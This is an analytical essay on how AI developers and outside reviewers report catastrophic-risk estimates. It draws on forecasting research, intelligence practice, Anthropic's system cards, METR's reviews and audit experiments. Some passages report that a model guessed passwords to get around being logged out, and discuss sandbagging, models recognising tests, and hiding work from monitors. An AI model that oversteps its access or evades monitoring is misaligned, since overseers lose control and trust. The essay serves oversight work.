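Researchers who study forecasts separate *calibration* from *resolution*. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about a fifth of the events they rate at 20% occur. Resolution is how well the forecasts distinguish events that happen from those that don't.

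Suppose two assessors each judge ten threats from a new model, and two of the ten materialise within a year. The first assessor gives every threat 20%. The second gives 50% to four threats, including both that materialise, and 0% to the other six. Both assessors are perfectly calibrated, but only the second's estimates help the developer decide where to put safeguards.

The Brier score, which also measured accuracy in the forecasting tournament, reflects this difference. The simpler form below counts only the squared gap for the event itself, so its figures are half as large. Lower is still better:

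- First assessor: (2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2²) / 10 = 0.16
- Second assessor: (4 × 0.5² + 6 × 0²) / 10 = 0.10

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, use a formula that splits the score into parts:

Brier score = base uncertainty − resolution + calibration error.

Base uncertainty depends only on how common the events are. Here it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for both assessors, and both have a calibration error of zero. Resolution is the average squared distance between the rate of events in each group of forecasts and the overall rate of 0.2. The first assessor's forecasts form a single group with an event rate of 0.2, so their resolution is zero. The second assessor's forecasts have a resolution of (4 × 0.3² + 6 × 0.2²) / 10 = 0.06, which accounts for the whole difference between the scores.

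A third assessor knows as much as the second but is afraid to commit, and says 35% for the four threats and 10% for the six. The resolution is still 0.06, but the hedging adds a calibration error of 0.015, for a score of 0.115. A reader who knows this assessor's record can correct the numbers. But if an assessor writes "possible" beside all ten threats, no reader can tell which four were more worrying.

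The scores don't show why the first assessor said 20% every time. The evidence may have given no way to tell the threats apart, or the assessor may have been able to tell and not wanted to say. A reviewer could find out by giving the same evidence to someone else and seeing whether they could tell the threats apart. Ten forecasts are also too few to establish calibration. Even if four independent threats each had a 50% chance, exactly two would materialise only 37.5% of the time.

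Scoring discourages some distortion. An assessor who believes *p* but states *q* worsens their expected Brier score by (*p* − *q*)². For the assessor with the 65% estimate, shading it to 20% would worsen the score by 0.2025, while retreating to 50% would worsen it by only 0.0225. A developer that scored its assessors this way would penalize that shading much more than the retreat to 50%, and it couldn't score a report that gave no probabilities.

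### Intelligence analysts and their readers

Intelligence analysts also write for powerful people who may dislike the answer. Mandel and Barnes studied 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government between 2005 and 2011. Experts from outside the analysts' division then determined what had happened.

If a forecast above 50% counts as a "yes", 94% of the analysts' forecasts were right. The forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Tetlock's earlier study of political experts.

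The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they rated as likely happened more often than they forecast, and events they rated as unlikely happened less often. When Mandel and Barnes made the forecasts more extreme, for example by changing 75% to 90%, the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. Mandel and Barnes warn other agencies not to copy this correction without first studying their own forecasts. Readers who already adjust for an analyst's caution would also be correcting the forecasts a second time.

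The analysts were more underconfident on harder questions and on questions that mattered more to policy makers, and each factor had its own effect. The effect of difficulty could reflect honest uncertainty, but the added effect of importance suggests that the analysts were also considering how a mistake could hurt them or their readers. In Policy Options, the researchers attribute the pattern to pressure on analysts to get the harder and more important calls right. They had no comparison group of analysts without that pressure, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. Difficulty and importance together explained only about an eighth of the variation in underconfidence.

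A similar comparison might help reviewers spot hedging in AI assessments. If a team's wording is vaguer on questions that could delay a launch than on equally hard questions that couldn't, uncertainty probably doesn't explain the difference. The reviewer would need many judgments and a fair measure of difficulty, which outsiders rarely have.

The Canadian analysts made few forecasts between 40% and 60%, so they were not simply playing safe. But the numbers appeared only in internal versions of the reports. An internal version might read "very unlikely [1/10]", while policy makers would get only the words. In about 16% of forecasts, the analysts used words such as "could" or "might" that were too imprecise to translate into numbers. Counting each of these as a 50% forecast worsens the overall Brier score from 0.074 to 0.097, which is still good.

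In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, the same researchers examined 3,622 forecasts, of which they could code 2,013. They translated the analysts' words into numbers and again found that the forecasts were well calibrated but underconfident. Easy topics did not seem to explain the good results.

Accountable professionals can therefore be cautious and still informative. AI assessors might not do as well, because most of the Canadian forecasts resolved within about a year and the analysts did not own shares in a company that wanted a particular answer.

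### What readers understand by "unlikely"

In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior official in the office that produced it, recalled in a 1964 essay that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. A State Department official told Kent that the official and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the people who had approved the sentence what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

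Ten years later, US officers who reviewed the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs put its chances at about 30%. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, said he had expected readers to take this as "not too good". Kennedy took it as encouragement. By his own account, Gray thought he had given a warning, but a reader could easily have suspected him of deliberately softening the estimate.

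Readers can misread probability phrases even when the phrases are defined. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues published an experiment with sentences from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which defines "very unlikely" as less than 10% and "very likely" as more than 90%. Volunteers interpreted both phrases as closer to 50% than the panel intended, even when they could look up the definitions. Their interpretations were more accurate when the sentences included the numbers. A later study in 24 countries found a similar pattern.

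US intelligence agencies have a written standard for analysts, Intelligence Community Directive 203. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, list the requirements of the 2007 version, which required analysts to express their uncertainty or confidence properly but didn't specify how. The 2015 version gives seven probability ranges. For example, "very unlikely" means 5 to 20%, "unlikely" 20 to 45%, and "likely" 55 to 80%.

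The directive also separates likelihood from confidence, and tells analysts not to state both in the same sentence. Likelihood is the chance that something will happen, while confidence depends on the quality of the evidence behind the judgment. "We are uncertain" could mean that the outcome is hard to predict or that the evidence is weak. Someone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. The assessor in the cyber example has fairly low confidence in the 65% estimate, because two more weeks of testing could bring it below 30%.

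AI developers could borrow this separation more easily than the ranges. The lowest range, "almost no chance", is 1 to 5%. The difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 matters a great deal for a catastrophe that could kill thousands of people, but the scale has no term for probabilities below 1%.

### "Very low" and "low" in Anthropic's system cards

Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic used almost the same words for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In April, it rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". In June, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 described the risk as "very low" and "higher than for previous Sonnet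 models".

Throughout this period, the label "very low" didn't distinguish one model from another. Readers could get some useful information about the direction of the risk from the comparisons between models, but a company can report that the risk is "higher" many times before it has to stop calling it "very low".

Anthropic kept the label "very low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 but used "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. It published the two cards two months apart.

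| | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | July 24, 2026 | September 22, 2026 |
| What Anthropic rated | Risk of "significantly harmful outcomes" that misaligned actions by its models substantially enable | Risk of "catastrophic harm from misalignment" |
| Rating | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview | Low |
| Main basis | No more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, and no more worrying in its alignment | The Risk Report of August 2026 |
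| Score on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit | Its best so far | Its best so far |

Opus 5.5 got the worse rating despite the record score that Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) advertises. The rating also depends on how far Anthropic trusts its tests and safeguards. Anthropic had raised its rating in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the company disclosed incidents. A reader who sees only "low" can't tell whether Anthropic thinks a catastrophe has become more likely or has less confidence in its old estimate.

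Anthropic also changed how it described the outcome it was rating. If the new phrase, "catastrophic harm", covers fewer outcomes than the old one, "significantly harmful outcomes", the rating rose for a narrower event, and the increase is larger than it appears from the labels. But Anthropic may have meant the same thing both times. A reader who compared the new rating with the May card for Claude Opus 4.8 might see no change at all, because Anthropic (2026) wrote there that catastrophic risks from deployment "remain low", although that sentence also covered biological weapons and automated research.

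It is hard to say what evidence would contradict a rating of "very low" or "low". The Opus 5 card's section on alignment risk gives no probability for "very low". Suppose it meant a 1% chance of catastrophe within a year, and "low" meant 5%. A year without a catastrophe would have a 99% probability under "very low" and 95% under "low", so someone who began by thinking the two ratings equally likely would end the year only 51% confident in "very low". A catastrophe would favour "low" by five to one, but that evidence would come too late to be of much use.

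Smaller observations can contradict the reasons for a rating much sooner. For Opus 5, Anthropic reported that its monitoring had found no deliberate underperformance on tests, no overtly malicious actions and no long-term strategic deception. Finding any of these would have undermined the argument for a "very low" rating. The model had tried to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. In one case, an earlier version was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to log back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic did not consider such behaviour a significant risk, because the model was only trying to finish its task. Anthropic did not say how many such cases, or how serious a case, would have changed its mind.

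The rating for Opus 5.5 relies on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which divides its argument into separate claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic hasn't noticed is "very unlikely". An outside tester could contradict the first claim before any catastrophe by showing that a model can reliably hide harmful work from Anthropic's monitors.

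The change in August is evidence that incidents can lead Anthropic to revise its ratings. But the Opus 5 card had come out only three weeks earlier, on July 24, and its "very low" rating is harder to defend if the company already knew about most of the incidents by then.

### When a test can't rule anything out

A writer who "cannot rule out" a danger could mean any probability above zero. The claim is most believable when the writer names a test that could have ruled the danger out and explains why it didn't.

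The Opus 5 card has a good example. Anthropic used to run a set of research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them probably lacked the skills to speed up AI research significantly. Opus 5 beat the best human thresholds on all but two of the tasks. Anthropic wrote that the set no longer provides evidence that the model falls short of the AI research capability threshold.

Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Opus 5 had not crossed it. The company relied on its staff's experience with the model and on internal measures of how much AI speeds up their work, which it publishes only in part for competitive reasons. The conclusion may be right, but outsiders can check less of the evidence for it than before. According to Webull, Anthropic kept its "low" rating for this risk in the August report but said it was less confident in the rating than it had been in previous reports. This is close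 to the standard in the intelligence directive, although "less confident" is also vague.

Anthropic wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold for known biological and chemical weapons. This was more than hedging, because the company applied the stronger protections to Opus 5 anyway.

Over several years, readers could also track how often a company uses such a phrase and what happens next. OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and confirmed them within a month. The phrase would have high resolution if OpenAI used it only for models like Astra, but it would be uninformative if OpenAI used it for every new flagship.

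### Signs an outsider can check

Stated probabilities are the most useful sign, because other people can score them later. A developer could give probabilities for events that resolve quickly, such as whether outside testers will get past a safeguard within three months. But Tetlock and Mellers point out that managers can improve their unit's accuracy by adding easy questions or reclassifying errors as "almost right", so someone should set the questions and deadlines in advance. A correct warning can also look wrong if the company acts on it and prevents the harm. Some assessors may defend an inflated figure as "the right mistake", because missing a danger would have been much worse. A precise number alone also doesn't show that the assessor believes it.

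Another sign of honest uncertainty is a specific account of disagreement. "Three of five reviewers put the probability above 70%, and two put it below 30%" is more useful than "reviewers differed" because it shows a split that an average would conceal. Kent's colleagues could have reported their estimates this way. However, a report can only include objections that people raised, so a team whose junior members have learned to keep quiet will look unanimous. A company can also print a harmless objection and leave out a serious one.

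Readers can check whether a report names the evidence that would change its conclusion, and sometimes whether the numbers fit together. In the candid report on the 40 networks, two weeks without improvement would lower the estimate from 65% to below 30%. If the assessor thinks there is a 30% chance of no improvement, an improvement has to raise the estimate to at least 80%, since 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 80% = 65%. An assessor who expects the new evidence to lower the estimate on average should lower it now. The check for named evidence fails if the company never runs the test, or if it picks conditions that are very unlikely to be met.

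A company's past revisions show whether it changes its mind in practice. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for eleven months, across 133 million conversations, on platforms where contractors rate its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the transcripts they read, but that Anthropic now thought other unknown problems were more likely. Anthropic also corrected its February report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz became more positive about the company, partly because it had revealed alarming things it didn't have to. His view depended on Anthropic not silently leaving out the worst, and a voluntary disclosure can't prove that.

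Comparing an assessment's confidential and public versions is the closest thing to a test for hedging. Most outsiders can't do this themselves, but they can find out whether anyone independent has. For the 2025 pilot report, Anthropic showed the redacted passages to an internal review team and to METR, and asked both whether the cuts were appropriate. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but the reviewers state that it did neither.

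Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review the August report with access to internal documents, and published the result. According to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the review described the report as mostly frank but found that one section was more reassuring than the full record justified and that the most informative incident was missing. Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair. A company's own model is a questionable judge of that company's honesty, but an outside reviewer could start by checking specific complaints like these.

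Even a perfect comparison of the two versions can't detect a finding that the assessor softened in the first draft.

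## Outside reviewers and protected ways to disagree

A reviewer who repeats the measurements can catch a finding that someone softened in the first draft. Economists tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants have had to hire outside auditors since 1996.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all said the system produced unreliable information, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper sampling at a textile plant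 cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors had evidently not taken all the readings they reported.

The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
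- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59% of the engineers' readings were over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, perhaps because making up a reading just under the limit cost less than taking a real one.

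Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported compliance in about 29 of every 100 readings. The new system cut this by 80%, to about 5. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so better auditors don't explain the result. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

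Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which part caused the results. They have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants can still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when someone checks a few readings. An auditor whose readings are never checked can take a higher fee and still accept a side payment. A government that copied only one of the four parts couldn't cite the Gujarat results as evidence that the part would work alone.

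Gujarat's auditors were outsiders before the experiment, yet nearly a third of their readings were false passes. An AI developer's statement that a third party has reviewed its assessment therefore means little until readers know who chose the reviewer and who checks the reviewer's work. The comparison is limited because nobody can check an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by measuring again, as engineers can with smoke. Someone could, however, rerun a random fifth of a developer's capability tests.

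### What METR found in Anthropic's reports

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. For the October 2025 pilot report, METR (2025) asked for more evidence and found the redactions justified on balance. Both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result, so the published report already reflected some of the reviewers' questions.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR received the unredacted text, a draft of Anthropic's internal critique, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought publishing them would have some downside for Anthropic without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could safely have released part of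 one passage.

METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". However, it had two major objections to Anthropic's argument. The model might have recognised some tests as tests and behaved better because of it. Anthropic also had little evidence about the upper limit of what the model could do on its own, and relied mainly on a small staff survey.

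METR revised some of its criticisms after Anthropic answered it privately. Anthropic told METR that an automated check for bad incentives in training had failed to run on 4% of the training environments, and that staff had reviewed those separately. METR then downgraded its objection. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in one published experiment, which had probably overstated the model's ability to complete suspicious tasks unnoticed. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have included such information in its own report.

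METR (2026) was harsher about the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. METR concluded that the report's evidence did not adequately support a rating of "very low", and that it would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had seen only that evidence.

Much of that evidence came from Anthropic's survey of 16 employees on whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the questionnaire, which Anthropic had shared privately. The most reassuring option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Employees who put the chance at 40% and at 0.1% would have chosen the same answer, so even a unanimous result couldn't show that the probability was very low. The heading above the key question also referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see",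 which might have nudged people towards a low answer.

Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It told METR in correspondence that one of the five people it had questioned again had still not directly answered the key question. Anthropic thought this person was "clearly answering something different" and had counted the missing answer as a "no". The mistake was small, but it made the result look more reassuring, and nobody could have found it from the public report.

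METR expected Anthropic to correct its report, so it published two reviews, one of the original and one that anticipated the corrections. The second review lists no problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence. METR recommends the first review, which keeps a record of what an outside reader had to point out.

Despite these criticisms, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied heavily on its own tests and on months of use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR published this review in May, about three months after the launch. METR (2026) similarly wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion about sabotage without several weeks of public use. A reviewer who had to answer before the launch would not have had this record of use, and might have had to disagree or ask for much more evidence.

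Anthropic had the right to redact the review of the research section or veto its publication, but did neither. It also let METR say publicly that a review was under way. People would therefore have noticed a veto, which makes vetoing less attractive to a company that wants to look open.

### Reviewers inside the company

A reviewer who starts from the company's report mostly tests the company's argument, but an embedded reviewer can also look for problems the company never noticed. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier AI developer. The evaluator found several weaknesses Anthropic had not known about. According to METR, one was "highly non-obvious"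 to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

The findings appear in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which also covers Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies provided nonpublic information but did not have to approve the report. METR states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. The assessment at Anthropic was still narrow. METR's account of it mentions no test of how staff respond when the monitoring system raises an alarm, and the two organisations had only tentatively planned a follow-up.

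The second embedded assessment followed the attack on Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August to investigate how its agents had behaved. They had planned to stay two days, but needed more time to ask how OpenAI had put together the data and to get fuller records.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine, or 200,000 entries for each day on site. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 to run. They couldn't question the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly. OpenAI could also redact any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

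In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an outside team with "ongoing access". The team would get desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic could redact material for security, legal or commercial reasons, or to protect other parties' confidential information, but it couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman then promised employee-like access at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

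OpenAI followed in November with its programme of four outside organisations. Sydney Von Arx has criticised their limited access to staff and Slack messages. If the criticism is right, they do not yet have the access that most employees have. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers grant every request for further access unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and share that reason with the reviewer. The reviewer could then publish a list of refusals so that readers know what the company chose not to show.

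### Who chooses, pays and edits

The arrangements so far differ in how much control the company keeps:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewer | What the company can keep out of the published review |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of the section on automated research | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | Sensitive information, or the whole review |
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report* | Four companies chose to take part | Some nonpublic information, but METR needed no approval to publish |
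| Investigation at OpenAI | OpenAI agreed to METR and Redwood Research | Any nonpublic information beyond the agreed description |
| Formal review under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic, with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust | Confidential information |

In Anthropic's formal review, reviewers receive every section of the Risk Report with almost no redactions, and may publish criticism of both the report and Anthropic's conduct. They can't have a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone there. Anthropic also rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on continuing to work with companies like itself.

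Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a Risk Report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed it. If pressure led the company to decide wrongly that a model was below the threshold, it would also not have to let an outsider check. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review even if Anthropic has not found that a model crossed the threshold. It had not done so for the August report, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, although METR reviewed the section on misalignment anyway.

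METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free computing credits. This avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needs a company's consent to do another evaluation. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses nonpublic information. A developer may also be more willing to invite reviewers when it expects favorable findings, so a critical reviewer might get fewer invitations even if no one ever asks for a softer report.

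Illinois' SB 315, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of their compliance with the law. Before the experiment in Gujarat, the law there also required audits, and the plants hired the auditors. Compulsory audits guarantee some work for auditors as a group, but an individual auditor who wants to be rehired still has a reason to please the client. If a developer could also edit the audit before the state saw it, the arrangement would be weaker than Gujarat's old one, in which the regulator received the auditor's report directly.

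A compliance audit is also narrower than METR's reviews. The auditor could confirm that a developer had published its framework and followed it without judging whether a 20% estimate should have been 65%. Anthropic's policy provides for a similar outside check about once a year, which covers its main procedural commitments but not the substance of its decisions. These audits could still catch a skipped test or a missing approval.

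Developers could copy more of the Gujarat package by paying into a common fund and letting a public body assign the reviewers. A second team could then repeat a sample of the first team's tests. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company, as well as standard terms that would stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want a non-profit body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards the government would approve. Some of these researchers work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess AI developers. They know the practical problems better than most, but their organisations could benefit from more demand for audits.

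Research on credit ratings supports the concern about repeat business. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

### Cost, secrecy and scarce expertise

Three weeks of one evaluator's time is a small expense for a leading AI developer. The time of its own staff may matter more, because they have to give reviewers access, supervise them and answer their questions, which leaves less time for other safety work. A permanent team would need less repeated preparation than a series of short visits. OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face incident had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", so preventing even one such incident could save more than many reviews cost, but nobody knows how many incidents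 reviewers would prevent.

Having outside reviewers work on site can help a developer protect its secrets. The developer can give them a company laptop in a locked room and stop them from taking copies away, which is safer than giving them remote access to sensitive systems. But reviewers on site may overhear things unrelated to their work. The developer could limit the risk by keeping them away from other teams and making them wait before they join a competitor.

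The legal risk is harder to manage. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A victim's lawyers might demand an AI reviewer's notes in the same way, so a company that volunteers for scrutiny could create evidence against itself that a more secretive competitor would not. A legal duty on every large developer to accept outside review would remove most of this disadvantage.

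Some developers might accept outside reviewers only if the developers could block publication of the findings. Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that would allow this, though the public would still have to be told when the review took place and what it was for. By the reasoning in the disclosure models, readers should then treat the missing findings as bad news, but that inference works only if companies rarely have an innocent reason to use the clause.

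The shortage of reviewers makes the Gujarat system difficult to copy. That experiment involved 42 audit firms in its first year, while only a few organisations can examine a frontier AI developer from the inside. Assigning one of three or four groups at random would offer little protection if they all depended on the same companies for access. Even METR said it lacked the expertise to investigate whether AI research gives an early warning of dangerous automation in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Teams from several organisations could fill some of these gaps, but the people they send would have less time for other evaluations.

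Safeguards against capture can make the shortage worse. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking a paid job at a bank they supervised. A similar rule for AI reviewers would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but would make the work less attractive to people whom AI developers want to hire. Rotation prevents reviewers from growing too close to a company's staff, but new reviewers have to learn its systems. A less burdensome precaution is to have the embedded team's findings reviewed by colleagues who never work on site at the developer.

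Even reviewers with outside funding depend on the company for access. An agreement could guarantee that access for a fixed term, so that a critical report would not end the work early, but the company could still refuse to renew it. Only a law, or a body that assigns reviewers without the company's consent, could remove that threat.

### Raising a concern from inside

Embedded reviewers may hear about problems that employees have not raised with their managers. But employees might also say less around the reviewers or move sensitive conversations elsewhere. Whether employees speak openly depends partly on what they expect to happen to them afterwards.

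In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then abandoned the practice. Anthropic promises in its current policy that any non-disparagement clause it offers will not stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists.

Anthropic's staff can report possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose among several recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The company promises to investigate, to protect the person from retaliation, and to update the board quarterly, including on reports it could not substantiate.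 In March 2026, Anthropic posted a revised reporting policy that lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. That could help someone who suspects a problem but doesn't yet have the solid data that many employees think they need before speaking up.

The channel is better suited to reporting broken rules than doubtful judgments. An assessor can report that the company skipped a required review, but would find it harder to report that a manager changed "probably" to "possibly", because both words might be defensible and the policy may not forbid the change. A channel for technical disagreement would have to let people dispute an estimate without accusing anyone of misconduct.

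At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the unredacted Risk Reports, and the company expects them to object if the public version leaves out too much. They understand the subject and can compare the two versions. But many of them own shares in the company, and each can assume that someone else will speak up. Anthropic could anonymously poll all of them on whether the public version gives a fair picture, and publish the result without revealing any redacted material.

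Outsiders can't easily judge how well such channels work. Anthropic must promptly notify its board of substantiated reports that involve a material safety risk, but says only that it "may" tell the public. A low number of reports could also mean either that there were few problems or that nobody trusted the channel.

California's SB 53 adds legal protection for employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which includes many of the people who write safety assessments. Their employer can't punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. They need reasonable cause for their belief, but they don't have to prove it.

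Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give anyone who files a report monthly updates on it, and brief officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. From 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of reports from these employees, which should show whether they use this route.

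The law protects a warning about a serious danger better than a complaint about wording. An employee who thinks that a system card's "20%" should be "65%" may be protected if the difference conceals a substantial danger or makes the statement misleading. If the disagreement is between 20% and 30%, it is less clear whether the law applies. Even a successful lawsuit comes long after the launch and may not restore a career in a small industry.

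### What aviation does with near misses

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's crew.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes identifying details before it shares its findings. The FAA can't use the reports to penalise the people who file them, except in cases of accidents and crimes.

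Pilots also have an incentive to report. If they broke a rule unintentionally and file a report within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine them or suspend their licence, even if it learns of the violation from another source. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have filed well over a million reports, which shows that people will use such a system. The reports can't be used to measure how common each kind of mistake is, because some people are more likely to report than others and some mistakes are more likely to be reported.

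SB 53 protects AI employees from retaliation, but it doesn't reward them or their employer in this way for admitting a mistake. A comparable AI programme could collect near misses that fall outside the incident reporting laws, such as a test that ran with the wrong tools or a warning that disappeared between drafts. The body receiving the reports would need to have technical expertise and no power to fine anyone. Lawmakers could offer leniency for honest mistakes that developers report promptly, while keeping penalties for deliberate deception.

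Anonymity would be harder to protect in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft on similar routes, so NASA can remove a flight number and still publish a useful account. Perhaps six people have run a particular test on an unreleased model, and their manager would recognise the report immediately. A programme for AI could hold reports until it had similar ones from several companies, but then the warning might arrive after the model's launch.
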